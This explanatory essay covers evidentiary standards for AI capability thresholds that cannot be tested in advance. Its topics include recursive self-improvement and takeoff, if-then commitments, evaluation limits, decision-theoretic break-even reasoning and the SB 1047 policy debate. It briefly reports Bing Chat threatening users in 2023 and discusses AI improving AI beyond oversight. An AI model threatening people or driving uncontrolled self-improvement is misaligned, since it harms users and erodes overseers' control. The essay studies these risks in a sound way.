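# Evidentiary standards for AI capability thresholds that cannot be verified in advance

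## What does it mean that a capability threshold cannot be verified in advance?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which some action should follow, such as tighter security or a halt to training. An evidentiary standard sets what evidence counts, and how strong it must be, before anyone may act on the claim that a model has reached that level. Testing the model can provide this evidence for many abilities, but for a few, no test will be conclusive until the ability already exists. The leading example is AI that speeds up AI research enough to set off self-sustaining progress.

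The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets a threshold for that ability. In the version that took effect in July, either of two findings meets it. One is that the models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of the doubling. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors when it crosses the threshold, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

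"Double the rate" here means making two ordinary years of progress in one year. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, since research also depends on other inputs.

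Now suppose that the company's internal test scores jump. It has to decide whether those scores reflect capabilities in general. It also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, and then work out how much of the gain came from automation. Finally, it has to judge whether the trend will reinforce itself. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had probably met it already.

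The pace is worth watching because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models, its developer might use that method to train a successor, and the successor might find the next one. If this loop runs fast enough, it leads to a takeoff, a period in which progress speeds up sharply because AI is doing the work of improving AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict many years of progress at today's rate within months. A doubled pace is a precursor to a takeoff, a smaller and more measurable change that serves as a sign that a takeoff is near. Anthropic intends its threshold to catch the start of the loop, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

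An evidentiary standard for a threshold that cannot be verified in advance must specify what evidence is admissible, how strong it must be, and who must supply it. Anthropic's rule admits expectations as well as observations. It sets a fairly low bar for the link to automation, which need only be plausible, and leaves the final judgment of the risk to the chief executive and a designated company officer. Disputes about "the evidence" often concern only one of these questions. For example, someone could accept the plausibility standard but object to a company judging its own risk.

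The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. Under a rule-in standard, action waits until someone shows that the capability is present, while under a rule-out standard, action follows unless someone shows that it is absent. If the evidence on Anthropic's pace came out at even odds, the company could carry on as before under a rule-in standard but would have to apply the safeguards under a rule-out standard. Rule-in standards tend towards misses, where nobody acts although the capability is present, and rule-out standards tend towards false alarms.

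An early critique, *Taking control* (2023), objected that the first company policies presumed advanced AI to be "safe until proven otherwise." In October 2024 Anthropic took the opposite approach and began to require an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold.

### From the intelligence explosion to if-then commitments

The worry about an intelligence explosion predates any system that could justify it. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting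 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). His argument is a deduction from a definition, and it includes no growth rate or description of what an observer would see beforehand.

Later writers argued mostly about how fast self-improvement would happen. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, recast Good's argument as a question about how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He expected fast gains, and debated this at length with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower growth spread over many competing projects. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes the fast version, in which a system uses its computing power to improve its own design and jumps from near-human ability to far beyond it. The dispute is partly about evidence, because a slow takeoff would leave a long record of accelerating progress that people could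 measure and respond to, while a fast one might leave almost none.

By 2023 a group of researchers had found a way to make policy without first settling that dispute. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), by METR's policy director Painter, recounts that METR, with advice from Paul Christiano and others, asked developers which capabilities they were not yet prepared to handle and what they would do if they found them. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set their own thresholds. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* the same month by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, also recommended if-then commitments,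 as these policies had become known.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and wrote the standard statement of it, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not. Karnofsky's example is a model that could advise an attacker on building a biological or chemical weapon. The attacker might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, that the attacker would succeed with the model's help. Past that point, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal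 it.

Much of the appeal of conditional commitments is that people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what should follow from a given finding. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than some testing, while someone who thinks it is imminent expects real safeguards soon. In effect, they settle the evidence question before anyone knows whom the answer will hurt. Such commitments are now a key part of developers' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of these frameworks, such as Amazon's, cover automated AI research as well as weapons and hacking. Keeping to the commitments can be difficult. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's latest risk report, complained that "our civilization seems to lack this technology" of agreeing beforehand and then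 following through (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

Even a sincere promise of this kind depends on somebody being able to check the "if."

### Why the check may fail

Sometimes a capability threshold cannot be verified in advance because no model has yet reached it. When Anthropic added its first AI research threshold in 2024, no model could have met it, and examining the models of the time could not have shown when a later one would. In this situation, developers can use forecasting and a safety margin, which Karnofsky calls a buffer, by acting on a precursor that falls short of the real threshold. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's original policy used a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, but the company dropped the number a year later because the science of testing could not support a precise one.

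In other cases the model exists and the developer tests it, but the results don't settle whether it has crossed the threshold. A model that fails may only have needed a better prompt or more tools, so a failure means little without serious elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Success is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorised something similar from its training data. The easy solution used to be what Painter calls an inability argument, in which testers give the model harder and harder tasks until it fails some, then conclude that it falls short of the threshold. This stops working when testers run out of tasks that models fail. METR built research exercises that took experts from leading laboratories eight hours, and in early 2025 Painter reported that models did about as well as those experts had done in their first two hours. Anthropic (2026) later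 wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and rested on judgments "more subjective than we would like."

To address this kind of ambiguity, developers need better measurements. They can write harder tasks or run controlled trials of uplift, meaning how much better or faster people work with AI than without it. They also need a rule, set in advance, for what to do if the results are still unclear. But a more precise test may be less closely tied to what it was meant to detect. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. That seems right, and it applies to Anthropic's doubling as much as to any benchmark.

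Better measurement doesn't help when the decisive observation comes too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from 2025, has a Critical level, at which the company requires safeguards during development and not only before release. For self-improvement, either of two indicators marks that level. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms the best human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up in the arrival of new model generations, sustained for several months. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both indicators come too late, and simple arithmetic supports this for the lagging one. Four months at five times the old pace would produce twenty months' worth of progress before the indicator confirmed anything.

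The remedy here is to move the trigger earlier and accept more false alarms. The same post contains a proposal to halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The two-month figure is debatable, but a tester can at least observe a model passing it before a takeoff. No test design removes the evidence dilemma, which is how to weigh early action on weak evidence against waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

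Sometimes the evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but everyone else still has to take METR's word. Anthropic's risk report of the previous February had also relied on evidence that Anthropic published only in summary, including internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

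No advance in the science of testing will fix this. It takes access: auditors with a right to see the data, and rules on what developers must disclose and to whom. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) takes up the second part, starting from the Seoul promises, in which the companies undertook to be transparent except where disclosure would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The exception covers a good deal of what one would want to know about automated research. Anthropic's policy has a narrower gap. The company must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold, but the company itself decides whether a model is past it. (A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also ask for a review.)

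One threshold can pass through several of these conditions. In 2024, a doubling of the pace of AI progress was a subject for forecasts. By early 2026 it was the subject of disputed tests, and by November 2026 much of the best evidence was in one company's files. So a general call for "more evidence" is not much use until someone identifies the obstacle.

### What developers can test now

Many thresholds can be verified in advance. The simplest kind is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can forecast before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to pick out models for stricter duties. But computation is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend it only as a first filter in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They place thresholds stated directly as risk at the other extreme.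 In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for such a threshold at present, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds as a workable option between the two.

Many capability thresholds can be tested today, if imperfectly. For weapons advice, the ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare their success. Nobody can run that experiment as stated because it would produce weapons, but Karnofsky describes workable substitutes, such as laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless agent. Hacking can also be tested. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical for cyber capabilities. For a later model,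 it announced, based on test results and expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This result was unwelcome and uncertain, but OpenAI reached it by examining a model that already existed.

Automated research can be tested in parts. Salvaggio, who doubts that self-improvement is close, points to a 2026 experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the technical setup for an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses and at noticing that an approach had failed. Researchers can give the same test to a better model next year. The doubling of overall progress can be measured only roughly and mostly in retrospect, and how to divide the credit for it is a matter of judgment. Whether a doubling would feed itself can't be tested before it happens, so any evidence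 available beforehand can only be indirect.

Uncertainty about the capability that cannot be tested also extends to those that can. Painter points out that if AI systems could automate AI research, it would become very hard to set an upper limit on what they might soon be able to do, and so to rule out the weapons and hacking capabilities as well. A test showing that a model cannot help build a weapon is good evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about the next models if nobody can say how quickly they will improve.

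## How strong must the evidence be before acting?

Anyone who acts on uncertain evidence risks a false alarm, and anyone who holds back risks a miss. How sure they need to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, turns this into a short formula. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability in question. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, and M the loss that acting would have averted if the capability is present. Acting wastes C with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Holding back loses M with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is the better choice when pM exceeds (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

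p > C/(C + M).

M must be the harm that acting prevents minus the loss that acting causes, because a halt to training causes the same loss whether or not the danger is real. If a halt causes a loss of 50 and prevents a harm of 250, M is 200.

Suppose a government is considering a duty on developers to report signs that AI is speeding up their research. If the duty has a cost (C) of 1 when AI is not speeding up research and averts a loss (M) of 200 when it is, the duty is worth imposing once the probability of a speed-up passes 1/201, or about 0.5%. For a halt to training that costs 50 and averts the same loss, the threshold is 50/250, or 20%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to M, so the units don't matter.

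At a probability of 5%, then, the government should require the reports and leave training alone. Each possible response needs its own standard of proof for "a takeoff is near". Courts have long varied their standards in this way. A civil court that considers both errors equally bad (C = M) should decide on the balance of probabilities, at 50%. A criminal court that thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one should require about 91%. The burdens of proof in disputes over AI apply the same idea more roughly, since a rule-out standard suits measures with small downsides relative to the harm they avert, and a rule-in standard suits measures with large ones.

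The figures above are invented, and one of them overstates the benefit of the reporting duty, since reports alone would probably avert much less harm than a halt would. If they averted 20 rather than 200, the break-even probability would rise to nearly 5%. M measures how much harm a particular action averts, not how terrible the catastrophe is, so a measure that doesn't work isn't justified however grave the danger.

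### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the idea behind the formula the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The standard statement is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner, as quoted by Bruce Wavell, compares the hypotheses that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. We should demand far more confidence about the drug, because how sure we need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be." Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. By the same reasoning, a tester who writes that a model "does not meet the threshold"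 has judged how bad it would be to be wrong.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that accepting hypotheses isn't the scientist's job. One hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake would do a different amount of harm in each, so no single level of confidence could be right for all of them. The scientist should report a probability and let whoever has to act use it. This fits the formula well, since the tester supplies p and the government supplies C and M.

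But testers make choices before they have any probability to report. Heather Douglas developed this point in 2000 using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists disagreed about whether slides of rat liver showed tumours. How a pathologist classifies borderline slides affects the eventual risk estimate. Tending to classify them as tumours makes false alarms more likely, while tending not to makes misses more likely.

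AI measurement also involves judgment calls. METR calculates time horizons using how long each task takes a skilled person, which it estimates by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. Either method is defensible, but including the failed attempts would mean crossing a threshold sooner.

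So Jeffrey's division of labour seems right as an aim, provided that testers also disclose the choices that affect their estimates. It leaves open who should set C and M. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice, because someone must weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of precautions should count. British nuclear regulators already make such judgements. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A developer deciding for itself would probably set the threshold too high. If it bore the full cost of a halt (50) but only a tenth of the averted loss (20), its private break-even probability would be 71% instead of 20%.

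### The value and cost of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. In practice a government can also commission a study and decide afterwards. A study is valuable only if some result would change the decision, and it is most valuable when the probability is close to break-even.

In the halt example, suppose the probability that the capability is present is 30%. Halting now has an expected loss of 35 (0.7 × 50). A study that settled the question completely would avoid that loss, because the government would halt only if it needed to. But if the capability is present, the harm may happen before the study ends. If the chance of that is q, waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × q × 200, or 60q, which is less than 35 only when q is below about 58%. If the probability of the capability is 50%, waiting is better only when q is below 25%. Real studies rarely settle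 a question completely, so these limits would be lower in practice.

Waiting and acting can both have irreversible effects. If the harm is permanent, a government that waits may lose the chance to prevent it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its costs are irreversible. Regulation can also be hard to reverse. Agencies and licensing rules may outlast the evidence that prompted them, and a company that loses its lead during a pause doesn't get it back when the pause ends.

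This favors measures that keep options open, such as a short pause that lapses unless someone renews it. If such a pause caused a loss of 5 and preserved the chance to avert a loss of 100, it would be worthwhile at a probability of just under 5%, but only if it really did lapse.

The risk of waiting also depends on how fast the technology is moving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold during a twelve-month study. If the study began when the best public models could handle tasks of 27 hours, the top of METR's recent range, it would end when they could handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Its findings would describe models that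 developers had long since replaced. If new safeguards then took six months to build, time horizons would have doubled five times since the study began, a 32-fold increase.

The pace was slower from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months (METR, 2026). At that rate, the level would have slightly more than tripled during the same twelve-month study. A review process designed for that pace could be badly out of date now.

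The factor of ten rests on the doubling time, which is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and a change of that size in the 3.6-month figure would put the twelve-month multiple between about eight and thirteen. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

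The same proportional rise in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed the 30-minute mark long ago, so this finding gives little reason to discount a tenfold rise from here.

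A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The harm from delay depends more on the growth rate than on this gap, and Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a year's delay for study would do much less harm than the factor of ten suggests.

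The arithmetic shows that q, the chance of being too late, rises with the length of the study, although a tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a catastrophe ten times more likely. A three-month study, over which horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8, may therefore be a better choice than a more thorough one that takes a year.

### How much would it be worth spending?

Governments can scale many responses to AI risk by choosing how much to spend on them. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked what share of gross domestic product (GDP) is worth spending each year to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy,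 so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. At the end of a period of some years there is a single chance, δ, that everyone dies, and δ falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the benefit from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of life and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety buys exactly as much expected future life as it costs in present consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

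s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. With values that Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so spending a little under 2% of GDP would be worthwhile.

The full calculation gives larger numbers. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending could in principle remove half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

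Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65.1% of the runs, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Giving modest weight to future generations raised the 65.1% to 84.2%.

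In 33.1% of the runs, though, the right amount to spend was zero, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones derives a rough test that multiplies the effectiveness of spending over the whole period by what people would pay to eliminate the part of the risk that can be removed. If the product is below 1, the right amount to spend is zero. The baseline product is 3, but it would fall below 1 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were five times less effective.

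The 65.1% figure is the share of simulated cases in which spending pays off. The cases come from ranges that Jones chose, so the figure isn't the probability that spending would pay off in reality. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. The result supports funding research and safeguards if they work, but it doesn't directly support a halt, whose main drawback would be losing the benefits of AI.

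### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

All of this requires a probability. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a usable one for human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no comparable record exists for extinction. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny risk, but it would describe today's technology, not the systems people worry about. There is also no reliable theory to calculate from. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they can count small ones and know the physics, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions.

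That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

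A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows them but never reports a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet by one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second forecaster was worse.

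By the rough test above, with Jones's other inputs at their baseline values, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk over ten years falls below about 0.33%. The AI experts' median, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is just under 0.4% per decade, and the forecasters' is about 0.05%. So whether to spend anything at all could depend on which group one believes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess isn't one. They therefore place the burden of evidence on whoever wants the restrictions, and set aside the possibility that forecasters are underestimating the risk. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

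The essay's case against precise extinction estimates is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out restrictions. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, and that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. The essay is itself confident about one uncertain claim, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A government that declines to act because the estimates are poor is still making a choice, which makes sense only if p is below break-even.

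The critique is also weaker against capability thresholds than against forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because such events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build up a record. They object that milestone definitions are either vague or too narrow to matter. That fairly describes the trouble with Anthropic's doubling threshold, but it is a measurement problem that developers can work on. M remains a matter of judgment, because it depends on how much harm would follow and how much of it a given measure would prevent.

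### Tiny probabilities and large benefits

As M grows, C/(C + M) shrinks towards zero. Someone who counts every person who might ever live could make M so large that a one-in-a-billion chance would justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They think it strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

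The worry is sound, but it applies only to some arguments for acting. Jones's calculation ignores future generations and values existing lives at the monetary value agencies already use for road and environmental safety, so small risks don't automatically justify action, as the zero-spending cases show. If any tiny chance of catastrophe counts, then so does the tiny chance that a halt leads to catastrophe, perhaps by leaving the field to a more reckless developer. The argument then supports both sides equally and can't guide a decision. It seems wise to distrust any case for action that fails when M is limited to harms people can describe and roughly price.

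The opposite mistake is to leave the benefits of AI out of C. If advanced AI would cure diseases, a mistaken halt would lead to deaths that could have been prevented. In earlier work, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. In the formula, raising C, the cost of a mistaken halt, from 50 to 200 raises the break-even from 20% to 50%. But a short pause postpones most of these benefits instead of destroying them, so C should depend heavily on how long the halt lasts. The benefits also increase M, because people with longer and richer lives ahead have more to lose.

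### Choosing without an agreed probability

People can sometimes choose well without agreeing on p. If one adviser says 6% and another says 15%, both should favour the original reporting duty, which breaks even at 0.5%, and oppose the halt, which breaks even at 20%. Their disagreement matters only for measures whose break-even point lies between their estimates.

When it does matter, one option is to choose a policy that does tolerably well across the whole range. A common method uses regret, which is a policy's expected loss at a given probability minus the expected loss of the best policy for that probability. The method is to find each policy's largest regret anywhere in the range, and then choose the policy for which it is smallest. In the invented example below, the capability would cause a loss of 200 if nobody acted, and estimates of its probability run from 1% to 40%.

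| Policy | Cost of a false alarm | Loss averted | Expected loss at 1% | At 10% | At 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Reporting duty | 1 | 20 | 2.8 | 18.9 | 72.6 | 42.6 |
| Security and outside testing | 10 | 120 | 10.7 | 17 | 38 | 8.7 |
| Halt to training | 50 | 200 | 49.5 | 45 | 30 | 47.5 |

Security and outside testing do much better overall than doing nothing or halting, although they are the best choice at only one of the three probabilities. They never turn out very badly, whereas doing nothing does at 40% and a halt does at 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a stricter rule, which would accept only policies that are worth having even at a probability near zero. Outside testing might still qualify if it also caught ordinary security flaws.

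The method has its own weakness because the answer depends on the range of estimates. If someone makes a good case that the probability could be as high as 90%, the largest regret for security and testing rises to 68, and the halt becomes the best choice. Somebody still has to decide which estimates are reasonable enough to include, but that is easier than agreeing on a single number.

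## Should governments wait for better evidence?

When estimates of a danger vary widely, governments can act on limited evidence or wait for evidence that narrows the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma." Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

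Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the report, and thirty governments nominated experts to advise on it. The dilemma the report describes also affected its first edition. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out the next month, OpenAI shared results for a new model, o3, which did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts made their assessments.

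The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, traces the dilemma to two causes. Researchers can't reliably predict or explain what models do, and developers don't disclose everything they know about their models. Waiting might help researchers understand models better, but it doesn't make developers disclose more.

Neither edition recommends a policy. The contributors disagree about how fast capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become, and they want governments with different values to be able to work from the same science. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour, in which scientists supply the probabilities and governments weigh the consequences. But a neutral statement of the dilemma can make acting and waiting look evenly balanced, when the better choice depends on how burdensome the particular action would be.

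### How "evidence-based AI policy" became a slogan

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, but let them decide most of what the plans contained. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

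On the same day, 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, sent Wiener a letter, which the committee's Democrats published. Lofgren complained that the bill favoured "hypothetical existential risks" over harms with ample evidence, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Her narrower, stronger objection was that the bill based liability on future guidance about tests to confirm that a model couldn't cause a "critical harm", when nobody had yet developed standard tests of this kind.

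Other opponents cared more about the industry. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Wiener answered that it simply required AI companies to carry out the safety tests they had already promised, KQED reported.

On 24 September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made the academic version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy." They asked for more research on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency, an early warning system, and a blueprint matching possible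 findings to policy responses.

Five days later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Newsom (2024) agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," but rejected any solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not how people used them, and so could miss smaller, more dangerous ones. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis.

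These people wanted different things. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to help produce his trajectory analysis. The analysis would be a forecast, so he wasn't asking for proof of harm. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) records that Lofgren wanted a federal framework based on empirical data. That December, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks. His position puts the whole burden of proof on those who want new rules, whereas the academics wanted governments to help gather the evidence.

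Asking what evidence would be enough is one way to tell these positions apart, because someone who refuses to say may oppose regulation regardless of the evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that the academics' blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments, and urged anyone calling for evidence-based policy to name concrete triggers for action.

### The case against a high bar

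Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence. They object to demanding a lot of it before passing any regulation, because governments will then neglect risks that are hard to study and reject rules that would help them learn more.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these usually cost little and produce information. SB 1047 included both kinds of regulation. Much of it dealt with plans and testing,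 but it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. It is easier to check whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group than to detect subtler biases in the words it associates with that group. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

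Other biases come from who does the research. AI researchers are disproportionately English-speaking men from a few countries, and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as the ways caste, religion and language affect fairness in India. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that the papers emphasised technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Large technology companies have also funded or employed most academic computer scientists at some point. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen signatories of the September 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, including a vice president at Meta, had industry affiliations that the call didn't list. An update in October acknowledged unlisted affiliations but didn't identify them.

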